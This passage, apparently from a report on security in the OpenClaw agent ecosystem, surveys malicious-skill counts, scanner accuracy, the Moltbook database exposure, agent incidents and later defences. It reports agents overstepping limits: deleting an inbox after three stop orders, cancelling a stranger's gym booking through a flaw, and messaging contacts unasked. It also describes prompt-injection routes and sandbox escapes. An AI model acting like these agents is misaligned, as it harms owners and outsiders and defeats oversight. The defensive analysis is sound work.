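| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | A high-severity weakness | 5.2% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Malicious skills, confirmed by running and reviewing them | 0.16% |

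Koi's 12% and the 0.16% in the last row could both be right, because Koi examined a small, new marketplace while a few accounts were flooding it with near-copies of the same skill. An owner's chance of installing a malicious skill also depends on which skills people choose, so neither figure measures it.

### What the scanners check

A marketplace with tens of thousands of skills has to rely on automated scans. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills as of 31 May.

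| Scanner | What it examines | What it tends to miss | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files and web addresses, for signs of known malware | Harmful instructions in ordinary language | 8% |
| Static analysis | Text and code, for fixed patterns such as exposed passwords | Whether a pattern suits the skill's purpose | 7% |
| SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA | The meaning of the instructions and the powers they call for, partly with a language model | Known malware in attached files | 49% |

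None of the three scanners fully observes what a skill does when an agent uses it. Their results also rarely agree. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one, and just 468 were flagged by all three.

ClawScan combines these results with information about the publisher, and a language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, gives the final verdict. ClawScan rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. One suspicious skill, from a known OpenClaw maintainer, controlled a Roku TV device but also accepted commands through routes that its description did not make clear. A skill can be rated malicious without harming its owner, as with a browser tool that promoted ways around websites' bot detection.

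SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, while VirusTotal flagged 150. An owner who relied on SkillSpector alone would have seen no warning on 93% of the malicious skills, but would have seen one on a third of the clean skills. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, attribute the disagreement to the scanners' specialisation rather than defects. This explanation is plausible because malware is often in attached files that SkillSpector doesn't fully examine. But they compared the scanners with another automated verdict and released no human labels, so readers can't tell from their data how accurate any of the scanners is.

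Scan results can also change sharply over time. Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal had flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills that had a result in March, compared with 8% of all skills at the end of May. The marketplace grew about fourfold in between, and the two teams may have recorded VirusTotal's verdicts differently, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the marketplace became cleaner.

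On another marketplace, Skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402, and all five flagged 33. For 2,887 flagged cases, the team then used a language model to examine the GitHub project around each skill, leaving out ClawHub's skills because they have no such project. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

Holzbauer and colleagues conclude that scanners greatly overstate how common malicious skills are. The other studies suggest the same, but the 0.52% figure is not an estimate of the share of skills that are malicious. The method clears a skill when the surrounding project looks legitimate, and an attacker can build a legitimate-looking project. The model also read only short extracts, and human reviewers checked only 18 projects.

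### False alarms and missed skills

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) provides the best independent test of ClawHub's scanners. Two reviewers with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scan results, then settled their disagreements. The skills came from a pool of 276 whose exact files the researchers could still verify. The percentages below are estimates for that pool.

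| Scanner | Flags the reviewers agreed with | Skills of concern that it caught | Acceptable skills that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 67% | 61% | 19% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 15% |

The reviewers flagged any skill that deserved a closer look, including for privacy or financial reasons, so VirusTotal's 25% doesn't mean that it missed three-quarters of the malware. Still, the reviewers had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged, so a clean result is only limited evidence that a skill is safe. The pool was small and contained only skills unchanged since March, and newer skills might give different results.

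False alarms are hard to avoid when malicious skills are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a marketplace has 65,000 skills, of which 200 are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The scanner would flag 180 malicious skills and 3,240 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct. If the marketplace blocked every flagged skill, most of the skills it blocked would be harmless.

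ClawHub's moderators closed more than 700 moderation issues in a month, according to OpenClaw's account from spring 2026. About 460 of these were requests for a new scan from authors whose skills the automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious. Correcting false alarms therefore took up much of the moderators' caseload, but the figures don't give the scanner's error rate, because honest authors are more likely to appeal than criminals, and many won't. For comparison, about 25,500 skills had a suspicious verdict at the end of May.

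Other users provide little help in judging a skill. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the listings in June had neither a star nor a comment. Download counts are weak evidence too, because people can download a skill without reading its instructions.

### Who publishes the counts

Most of the companies that count malicious skills also sell protection against them, and alarming totals help to sell it. Koi ended its ClawHavoc report by recommending its own skill checker, Clawdex, and its commercial product. Unit 42's report lists a Koi product among those that protect Palo Alto Networks' customers, which suggests that the two companies are not commercially independent. Snyk, which also has a skill scanner, found critical flaws in 13.4% of the 3,984 skills it surveyed, according to Holzbauer and colleagues.

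The headline percentages are less trustworthy than the individual findings. Koi published the names of all 341 skills and digital fingerprints of malware files, which other researchers could check. Unit 42 described how each of its five skills worked, and OpenClaw agreed that they should be removed. The companies had more freedom in deciding what to call malicious and which period to study. A count taken during ClawHavoc will look worse than one taken across several marketplaces over a longer period.

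OpenClaw has the opposite interest, since a frightening number could drive users away. In their joint paper, OpenClaw and NVIDIA decline to estimate how many skills are malicious. That decision is sound because they had no human labels, but it also suits both organisations. University researchers are not neutral either when they present their own detector. Xiong and Zhang had no scanner to promote, which makes their small test more useful than its size suggests.

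### ClawHub's current vetting

ClawHub had 68,096 listings on 14 July, up from about 33,400 in March. Its audit pages now combine SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner and an overall risk analysis. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* has two undated versions, and only one also lists VirusTotal. A.I.G supplies evidence to ClawScan but can't block a skill by itself. The current version of A.I.G can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains one until Tencent fixes the flaw.

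OpenClaw does not treat a skill as malicious just because it is powerful. ClawScan checks whether the skill discloses its powers and whether they fit its purpose. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but a dishonest author can write a convincing disclosure. The false finance skill openly stated its harmful requirement. OpenClaw tells users that an audit does not guarantee safety.

Users can report malicious or misleading listings to ClawHub. For accidental flaws in a skill's code, OpenClaw refers them to the publisher, because ClawHub doesn't repair other people's skills. The careless practices that make up much of the 26% may therefore remain until the skills' publishers fix them. In June, Koc and colleagues described digital signatures for skills as proposed but not yet implemented on ClawHub. A signature would let an agent detect changes made to a skill after publication, but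 not whether the original was safe.

Outsiders can now test part of the process. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), a free tool released in June, lets anyone run several scanners on a skill, and a July version can compare the scanners on standard test sets. Other evidence has become harder to get. Xiong and Zhang report that ClawHub's public archive of skill files went offline between March and June, and that the site stopped showing users' comments.

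ClawHub shows its audits to everyone. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Anthropic began scanning add-ons for Claude in August, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats. Anthropic tells everyone else to read the code themselves.

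## Incidents and reports from users

Incident reports describe problems that occurred with a persistent agent, or that someone believes occurred, while tests, scans and audits mostly show problems that could occur. Some incident reports are much better verified than others.

| Event in 2026 | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes its owner's email | The owner's posts and a screenshot | Agent's mistake, which the victim confirms |
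| An agent sends over 500 unwanted messages | The owner's account to a reporter | Agent's mistake, which the victim confirms |
| An agent sets up a dating profile | The owner's account to a reporter | Agent's mistake, which the owner confirms |
| An agent removes a stranger from a gym waitlist | The owner's account and the agent's messages | Harm to an outsider, which the owner confirms |
| Moltbook leaves its database open | Two separate discoveries and a reporter's check | Open data, with no known theft |
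| Owners leave their agents' control panels open | A researcher's search | Open data, which the researcher read |
| An add-on copies developers' keys | An anonymous Reddit post | Allegation |

None of the first four cases involved an attacker.

### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January. Gizmodo described it as a Reddit-style site where agents post and people watch. Each agent has a secret token that proves its identity to the site. The founder, Matt Schlicht, had an AI assistant write all of the site's code.

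Moltbook stored its data in Supabase, a hosted database service. Websites that use Supabase normally include a public key in their pages, and separate rules determine what a visitor with that key can read or change. Moltbook had not set those rules, so anyone with the public key could access the whole database.

At least two people independently discovered the Moltbook backend misconfiguration. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly took his finding to 404 Media, which published the first report on 31 January. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media checked the database and confirmed that the agents' tokens were readable. The cloud security company Wiz contacted Schlicht's team the same evening.

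Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* gives the fullest account of the Moltbook incident. The database held 1.5 million tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. One table held 29,631 email addresses from people waiting for a new product, and another listed more than 17,000 owners. These add up to more than 35,000, so either many owners had no address on file or the two tables overlapped.

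Anyone holding an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent on Moltbook. The token alone did not give access to the owner's computer, although 404 Media's headline about taking "control of any AI agent on the site" could suggest that it did. The private messages may have been more valuable to a thief, since some contained plain-text keys for other services, including OpenAI's.

Moltbook's first repair stopped outsiders from reading the sensitive tables, but they could still change posts, which Wiz proved by editing a live one. A hostile edit would have been an indirect prompt injection that could reach many agents, because agents visited the site on a timer. Moltbook finished the last repair just over three hours after Wiz's first message. It also replaced every agent's token. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) dates the site's restart to 3 February.

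SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the data before the fix. This is weak reassurance because Wiz's report does not mention a search of the access logs, and others could have found the flaw, as two outsiders did within days of the launch.

*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who got around Moltbook's check for human users and ran spam and prompt-injection campaigns through ordinary posts, without needing the database to reach agents. The campaigns show attempted attacks but do not establish that agents obeyed the injected instructions.

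### How many agents joined Moltbook

Published figures for Moltbook's size range from 32,000 agents to more than 2.8 million. The large numbers count registrations, and anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple script. Two studies, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), instead counted the agents they found in posts and comments collected from the site.

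| Count | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37,642 | Late January | Registered agents | Gizmodo |
| 1.5 million | 31 January | Tokens, one for each registered agent | Wiz |
| About 17,000 | 31 January | Owners of those agents | Wiz |
| 2.6 million | "First weeks" | Registered agents | Shapira and colleagues |
| 175,036 | Up to 29 March | Distinct agents found on the site | *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* |
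| 184,909 | Up to 6 October | Agents that had ever posted or commented | *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* |

The 32,000 figure is probably an earlier reading of the counter that Gizmodo saw. A picture of the site's homepage in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows the figure of more than 2.8 million.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* estimates that about 12% of registered accounts were active, but it divides a count of active accounts through October by the 1.5 million registrations from the launch. Using the roughly 2.9 million registrations that Moltbook listed in June would make the share about 6%. Weekly activity peaked at nearly 124,000 agents during the launch, then quickly fell by more than a factor of ten.

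The 1.5 million exposed tokens affected far fewer people. Wiz's figures give an average of 88 agents per owner, and some of the owners may be duplicates. *The Moltbook Illusion* found 18,651 owner accounts on X, of which 31% had no followers, so people may have created those accounts only for Moltbook. Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post, which makes viral posts from the site poor evidence of what agents do on their own.

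### A deleted inbox

On 23 February, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted that her OpenClaw agent had deleted her inbox. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. The same workflow had run safely for weeks in a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

Willison reproduced Yue's post and described her screenshot. The agent set out to trash every email from before 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then told it to stop three times in the next three minutes. The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to her Mac mini to stop them there.

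It is less clear how much mail she lost. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it attempted to delete emails. The command in the screenshot excluded recent mail, and most email services let users recover messages from the trash.

According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary left out her instruction. This is plausible, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which she was less certain. She had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and wondered whether she had missed one.

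Compaction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after new orders to stop. The orders may have waited in a queue while the commands ran, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. A session transcript could help distinguish these two cases, but it wouldn't show exactly what the model had received.

Whatever the cause, Yue's condition existed only as text in a conversation. Compaction would not have removed a mail permission that let the agent read messages but not delete them.

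### Unwanted messages and a dating profile

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, first used OpenClaw to send himself a news digest each morning. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), he says that after he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged other contacts. Boyd called the software "half-baked". That complaint is fair, but it doesn't identify the cause, because a bug in the message adapter and an error by the model would have looked the same to the recipients.

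Small errors also accumulate in long tasks. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy at each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, such a system completes all 20 without a mistake only 36% of the time.

Jack Luo, a computer science student, had set up his agent to explore its abilities and connect to platforms made for agents, according to an AFP story carried by the Taipei Times (2026). The agent took this vague instruction further than he expected. It joined MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for matches on their owners' behalf, and wrote him a flattering profile. Luo had not explicitly asked for a profile and said that this one did not represent him authentically.

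AFP also found at least one MoltMatch profile that used photos of a Malaysian model without the model's consent, according to The Standard's *Hot bots AI agents create surprise dating accounts for humans*. This is a clearer case of harm to an outsider, but a person could have supplied the photos, so an agent was not necessarily at fault.

### The gym waitlist

Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer, asked his OpenClaw agent to book gym classes. The agent found that the booking system accepted reservations far beyond the gym's normal limit and did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation had made it. ABC News in Australia reported this in August, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes from the report in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026).

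The agent then cancelled the place of the stranger who was first on a waitlist, which moved Bird from fourth to third. Bird asked it to undo this, but it could not. The AI Incident Database lists the model as Claude Opus 4.6 and the date as 30 April, more than three months before the story became public.

Accounts differ on whether Bird prompted the cancellation. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), Bird asks to move up the list and the agent then finds a way. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent had already cancelled the stranger's place when Bird asked. The agent's message describes the cancellation as a completed test, which fits The Next Web's version slightly better. Depending on the version, the agent either took an improper shortcut to a goal its owner had set or harmed someone before he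 had mentioned that goal.

The case has less independent confirmation than the amount of coverage suggests. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, issued a notice on 11 August, but the notice relies on ABC's report (ASD, 2026). Bird's original blog post appears to have gone offline.

An experiment provides better support for Bird's account. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the security company Aikido built a simulated gym and ran the same model in OpenClaw ten times. The agent got around the booking limit in nine runs and cancelled another user's reservation in two. With so few runs, the true cancellation rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, but two cancellations are enough to make the account believable.

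The agent found and used the missing check for an owner who only wanted to book a class. The missing check was an ordinary flaw that a skilled person could have exploited by hand. No hostile text was involved, so a defence against prompt injection would not have helped.

### Stored credentials

An agent needs a separate key or login for nearly every service it uses, which makes it a convenient place to steal them. Okta's *Agents run amok* reports that O'Reilly searched for OpenClaw control panels that owners had left open through badly configured proxies, and found keys for outside services, chat-bot tokens, signing keys, full conversation histories and file attachments. Okta has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells identity software, but O'Reilly's finding closely matches the January case in MITRE's catalogue, in which a researcher read stored credentials.

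Theft of a key is harder to establish than exposure, because a thief who copies the key leaves the original in place and can use the copy from another computer. The owner may notice only when a large bill arrives, and even then may not be able to tell whether the key leaked from an open control panel, a private message on Moltbook or a malicious skill. Replacing every key after an exposure is therefore sensible even without signs of misuse.

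### Reddit posts and GitHub issues

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) covers cases beyond those that reached the news. The three York University researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit communities, dated January to July 2026, and 358 issues with a security label from OpenClaw's GitHub page. Two language models screened the posts, and both flagged 1,218 of them. The researchers reviewed those by hand and kept 162. They also kept 180 of the GitHub issues.

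Akhond and colleagues checked for reports the screening had missed by reading 200 posts that both models had rejected, and found none relevant. The miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Among 20,000 rejected posts, that would mean up to 300 missed reports, more than the 162 they kept. They therefore treat their counts as lower bounds.

They then labelled each report using the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's standard list of software weaknesses. A label means the report contains evidence of a weakness, not that anyone confirmed an attacker could exploit it.

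| Category | Labels | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | An agent or visitor can do more than the owner intended |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Private chats, files or keys become visible |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text influences the model or a tool |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | A skill or other add-on runs unsafe code |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | The agent stores keys without enough protection |
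| Network | 22 | 4.2% | A service accepts connections it should refuse |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | A task runs without limit |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Logs, alerts or approvals are missing |
| Total | 521 | 100% | |

Reddit posts account for 63% of the labels but fewer than half of the reports, because a single post often lists several worries. The shares therefore depend heavily on Reddit, the less detailed of the two sources.

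The 162 posts also mix events with warnings, so they can't be counted as 162 incidents. One owner's agent got stuck in a loop overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Another owner's agent sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission. But the post that gave the paper its title describes what a malicious email could do, and another repeats a figure from January's news of more than 900 exposed gateways. An anonymous claim that "real devs" had installed something that copied their cloud credentials may well be true, but it can't be checked from the quoted post.

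Injection accounts for 17% of these labels, whereas only 2% of the 470 spring advisories concerned the context window. The York injection category is broader and includes ordinary failures to check input, as well as prompt injections that OpenClaw's rules exclude from its advisories.

### Remedies that owners recommend

Akhond and colleagues also examined the 1,787 comments under the Reddit posts. They found 543 practical suggestions in 315 comments and sorted them into seven groups.

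| Group | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and least privilege | 27% | A GitHub token that can only propose changes |
| Isolation | 17% | A container with read-only permissions |
| Monitoring and auditing | 14% | A trace of what the agent did |
| Checks on skills and plugins | 12% | Writing skills instead of downloading them |
| Credential management | 10% | Separate, limited keys for each service |
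| Human oversight | 10% | Confirmation before every change |
| Network restrictions | 10% | No public access to the gateway |

The shares show only how often people recommended each precaution. The known incidents provide a rough check on how well the precautions work. Yue had told the agent to ask for confirmation before any change, but the instruction failed because nothing outside the conversation enforced it. Limited mailbox access, a precaution from the most often recommended group, would probably have prevented the deletion. Isolation would have done little to protect Yue or the stranger at Bird's gym, because both agents acted through services their owners had deliberately connected.

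Narrow permissions also offer limited protection. Bird's agent needed permission to manage bookings, and the gym's system let any user with that permission cancel other people's bookings, a flaw only the gym could fix.

Akhond and colleagues conclude that these protections should be built into the agent so that owners don't have to add them by hand. One of the GitHub issues led to such a change, a screen that shows pending actions and requires explicit approval.

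### Rates, silent victims and causes

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases without knowing how many agents were running and how many tasks they completed. Successful errands rarely become news, and nobody counts them. Bret Greenstein, an executive at a consulting firm, told Goldman that his agent had arranged a dry-cleaning pickup by email, watched the doorbell camera to confirm it and notified him when it was done. Reporters also choose striking stories, and Yue's spread partly because she works on keeping AI under control.

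Some victims never learn that an agent was involved. The person who lost a place on the gym's waitlist had no obvious reason to suspect one, and an owner may not know that somebody copied their Moltbook messages. Akhond and colleagues note that public posts also leave out private disclosures and most company installations, where an incident could do more damage and the people involved have more reason to keep quiet.

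Case reports seldom prove a cause. Aikido's test makes it more likely that Bird's agent behaved as he described, but its results for Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw don't show whether the model or the framework mattered more. Separating their effects would require testing another model in OpenClaw and Opus 4.6 in another framework. To test whether compaction caused the deletions in Yue's inbox, someone could repeat the request many times on a copy of a large mailbox, with compaction on and off, and count how often the agent starts deleting without permission.

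## What developers and governments have done in response

OpenClaw's developers have tightened how the program asks for permission, handles passwords and gets updates. By default, it still runs commands outside a sandbox and stores secrets unencrypted, which critics object to. Governments have restricted the software in some workplaces, warned about particular flaws and begun work on standards.

### The developers' own list

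In his spring post objecting to *Agents of Chaos*, Steinberger also listed the changes the project had made. Outsiders can confirm some of them.

| Change that OpenClaw reports | Outside evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller core, with more functions moved into plugins | The code is public, but no outside review has measured the benefit | An owner who installs the plugins gets much of the code back |
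| Stricter allowlists | Suwansathit and colleagues quote several of the fixes, and OSV lists another | Whether the lists cover every route to the same action |
| References in place of stored secrets | Only the developers' documentation | How many owners have moved their old passwords |
| Automated checks on new code | Trail of Bits still found 24 flaws in the summer | How many of those flaws were older than the checks |
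| More maintainers | GitHub's blog profiles them | How much of their time goes to security |

Steinberger used to publish releases alone but now shares the work with another employee of the foundation. Each release follows a script and needs sign-off. Automated tests run the whole agent on every proposed code change, and several tools scan the change for weak code before it is merged. Tencent, which makes its own agent based on OpenClaw, has assigned full-time maintainers and reports flaws directly to the project.

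The command filter was apparently still unfinished in August. The notes for version 2.0 list new fixes for escaped line breaks, shortened options and programs that hide other commands, problems that closely resemble the three mismatches from February. The newer fixes are safer because the filter now more often refers a command to a person when the command's effect is unclear.

### Permissions in version 2.0

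According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, version 2.0 (2026.8.1) ties each approval to one request, with a particular command, session and person. The program also rechecks a reviewed script before running it, in case the file has changed. If the owner removes a device, its old access ends. These changes address two problems that Trail of Bits found that summer: the program could check one thing and act on another, and it could let a task continue after its permission had ended.

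The check doesn't cover everything the script loads. The developers warn that if a software package the script depends on changes, approved code may behave differently from what the owner reviewed. An exact record of what someone approved also doesn't show that they read it. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, most people let a dangerous command through.

Owners can also give a recurring task a standing permission, so that they don't have to approve it each time it runs. The approvals page shows the exact command and how often the task has used it, and the owner can withdraw the permission before the next run. This is a reasonable compromise for a fixed command, but it would be riskier for one whose effect depends on an email or web page the agent has just read.

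Each session now has one of four levels of access: read-only, guarded, workspace or full. Only administrators can grant full access. An existing session without a level keeps its earlier settings after the upgrade.

Some new convenience features reduce the owner's control. On a private network, OpenClaw can automatically approve another machine after checking its identity through SSH, a standard system for remote logins. This feature is on by default, so an owner who wants to approve every machine by hand must turn it off.

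Version 2.0 also added shared cloud sessions, with roles that let people read, suggest changes or take part directly. These roles don't isolate hostile users from each other. Without a sandbox, commands from any user's full-access session run on the gateway's own machine and can reach the same files and network.

Pogorelec also points out that the browser keeps part of the conversation in an unencrypted file to make the page load faster, which is a privacy risk on a shared computer. An incognito mode keeps the conversation out of the normal transcript and memory, but Pogorelec notes that the model provider still receives every message and the person running the gateway can watch.

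### How OpenClaw protects passwords and keys

An agent often needs a key to use a service, but the model doesn't need the key itself, so OpenClaw can give it a placeholder. The owner enters the real key on a protected settings page, the agent puts the placeholder in its request, and a proxy replaces it with the real key when the request is sent to an approved destination. If an injected instruction makes the agent post the placeholder in a public chat, readers can't use it to log in.

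This is an improvement over keeping keys in prompts and transcripts, but OpenClaw's *Secrets* describes its limits. The owner has to turn on the proxy for commands the agent runs. The approved service might send the key back in its reply, where the agent could read it. The placeholder also doesn't stop the agent from misusing a service it has permission to use. In the memory experiment with Stripe, for example, the agent issued refunds after reading a false note, and hiding the payment key would not have prevented that.

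The keys themselves are in a database on the owner's computer. OpenClaw states that they "are not encrypted at rest" and relies on file permissions to keep other accounts on the computer from reading them. Those permissions give little protection against the agent's commands, which normally run under the same account as the gateway. Without a sandbox, an injected command could in principle bypass the placeholder by reading the keys directly from the database.

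Encrypting the keys would protect them on a stolen disk or in a copied backup, but the gateway has to decrypt them to use them. If the decryption key were on the same computer, a misled agent might be able to read it too. The developers recommend an external password vault for owners who need stronger protection, and a sandbox to keep the agent away from the files.

### Whether later releases changed the defaults

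OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, published after version 2.0, still says that sandboxing is off by default and that commands run on the gateway's machine without prompts by default. Companies that want stricter settings have to configure them. OpenClaw provides one command that shows where the agent's commands will run and another that audits the settings.

OpenClaw's September release, v2026.9.1, made smaller repairs. OpenClaw says that one stops a downloaded archive from writing outside its installation folder, and another shows from the start when a session has inherited full access. The main features it lists for October's v2026.10.1 are skill discovery, add-on apps and full backups, none of which changes either default.

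A user tested OpenClaw version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini with a small local model. According to ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026), the agent read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace, though it refused one request to create a file there. OpenClaw's own audit had already reported a critical problem because sandboxing was disabled while web access was on.

No sandbox was running, although ClawBeat describes this as an agent reaching beyond its "intended sandbox". The agent acted within its documented capabilities. It refused one request but was willing to delete a file outside the workspace, so the model's choices did not serve as a boundary.

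### Why the defaults are loose

OpenClaw defends running commands without approval as "intentional UX" (user experience), which is understandable because security restrictions can also block useful work. OpenClaw's standard Docker sandbox, for example, has no network connection and a read-only system, so a command inside it can't upload the owner's tax records or download a program. Many people installed the agent to do tasks like downloading programs.

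Other restrictions also make agents less useful or harder to set up. An agent that asks before every command can't finish a job while its owner is asleep. Separate gateways keep two people's data apart but also prevent them from sharing one assistant that remembers what both have told it. An external vault is one more service to set up, and a sandbox needs Docker or a similar tool.

Steinberger writes that ordinary users lost some features because of the spring's security work, and that most of this work addressed threats from multiple users, which someone running an agent on a laptop would never face. The complaint is fair for some of the channel and permission fixes. It applies much less to the sandbox, because a person who uses the agent alone still receives email from strangers.

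Safeguards also differ in how much they reduce an agent's usefulness. SeClaw was the safest agent in the comparison by Li and colleagues but completed far fewer ordinary tasks than OpenClaw. In the VeriGrey tests, allowing only the tools that a task needed reduced usefulness only slightly. Developers could therefore make some restrictions standard, particularly for routine jobs whose tools are known in advance.

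The default setting also affects which owners have to act. If the sandbox is off by default, a cautious owner must learn that it exists, install it and check that it is running. If it is on by default, an owner who needs more access would have to ask for it, and would at least know that they had made a choice. Having it on seems better for people without security training, who are also the most likely to give up if the agent can't do what they asked.

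According to Pogorelec, the guided setup in version 2.0 stops before making any changes if the installation would be reachable over a network without authentication. Few legitimate uses need an agent that anyone can control, so this restriction limits owners very little.

### Agents built around isolation

NanoClaw and NemoClaw start from isolation and then give the agent what it needs. They differ in how much they put inside the walls.

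| Set-up | What it isolates | Isolated by default? | What a misled agent could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw as installed | No commands | No | Anything that the owner's account can do |
| OpenClaw with its Docker sandbox | Commands and other sandboxed tools | No | Misuse email and messaging tools outside the sandbox |
| OpenClaw's cloud workers | A session's coding work, on a temporary machine | No | Write harmful code or misuse the access given for that job |
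| Hermes Agent with a separate backend | Commands, file access and Python code | No | Misuse the services that the backend can reach |
| NanoClaw | Everything the program runs | Yes | Misuse accounts that the owner has connected |
| NVIDIA's NemoClaw | The whole OpenClaw agent | Yes | Misuse connected accounts or follow poisoned memory |

OpenClaw's developers prefer to isolate the tools in a sandbox and leave the gateway outside it, so that an injected command can't reach the gateway's stored passwords unless the owner has given the sandbox access to them. NemoClaw instead puts the whole agent in a sandbox, which limits the damage from a bug in the gateway itself, the part of the program with the most serious advisories in the spring.

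The tool sandbox has become harder to misconfigure since then. If the owner requires a sandbox and none is available, the command fails instead of running on the main computer. OpenClaw also checks each folder the sandbox can open, both before and after following any links in its path, so a shortcut to a forbidden folder shouldn't get through. The owner can relax the list of permitted folders but can't turn off the list of forbidden ones.

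Cloud workers go further by moving a session's coding work to a temporary machine. The machine holds no permanent keys for the model, GitHub or the cloud provider, and its login to the gateway lasts ten minutes. The full transcript stays on the gateway. An attacker who took over the machine would get the work in progress and a limited view of the conversation, which is much less than they would find on the owner's laptop.

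Isolation software has flaws too. The most severe part of Claw Chain let an attacker write files outside OpenShell, the sandbox that NVIDIA helped develop for these agents. According to *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), Anthropic only partially mitigated a reported flaw that let its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, escape its isolation and reach files on a Mac.

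A container also doesn't restrict what an agent does with the accounts it is allowed to use, which matters more to most owners. It would not have protected Yue's email or the stranger's place on the gym waitlist.

OpenAI runs its own persistent agents in sandboxes, with automatic review of actions, a separate identity for each agent, and monitoring. Trusted services control the whole system. These controls are stricter than those a new OpenClaw user gets, even though OpenAI supports the project. Maintaining them all is feasible for a company with a security team but probably not for an individual with a Mac mini.

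### Government restrictions and guidance

China took the most direct action, limiting the use of OpenClaw at state bodies and banks in March 2026. Such a restriction protects the office computers it covers without waiting for the developers to fix anything, but it doesn't cover an employee's agent at home, which may still read forwarded work messages. Tencent, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies still offer agents built on OpenClaw.

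The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's standards are normally voluntary, though they can become binding when a law or contract refers to them. A standard could eventually settle matters that products now handle differently, such as how an agent proves whom it is working for, but it won't change the settings of agents already in use.

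Most other official action has consisted of notices and advice:

- The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's advice on prompt injection in December 2025.
- Belgium's national cyber response team urged owners to install the fix for CVE-2026-25253 immediately. Spain's institute listed the same flaw, and CISA assessed it on 3 February.
- Thailand's response team warned about Claw Chain after Cyera's disclosure in May.
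- The Australian Signals Directorate issued its notice about the gym waitlist on 11 August.

The notices about particular flaws are the easiest to follow, because the owner only has to install a certain version. They soon go out of date, and they don't help when an agent misbehaves while working as designed. The British advice to limit what a misled model can do will last longer, but it is harder to follow because someone has to decide what each agent needs.

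### Which measures researchers have tested

Researchers have tested only a few of these defences by attacking the same agent with and without them. Limiting the agent's tools stopped most attacks in the VeriGrey tests, while putting markers around outside text hardly helped. Making the agent ask before changing its memory or identity files held back most hostile changes, but also nearly all legitimate ones. In a small independent test of ClawHub's vetting, its scanners missed many skills that reviewers considered worrying.

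The smaller core, the extra maintainers, the password placeholders and the government restrictions rest on expert judgement, as do most of the remedies that owners recommend to each other on Reddit. Some of these measures have more uncertain effects than others. A command in a sandbox without a network connection can't send data over the internet unless the sandbox fails, and this is clear without a large trial. It is much harder to predict how a smaller core affects the number of successful attacks, because attackers may turn to the plugins instead.

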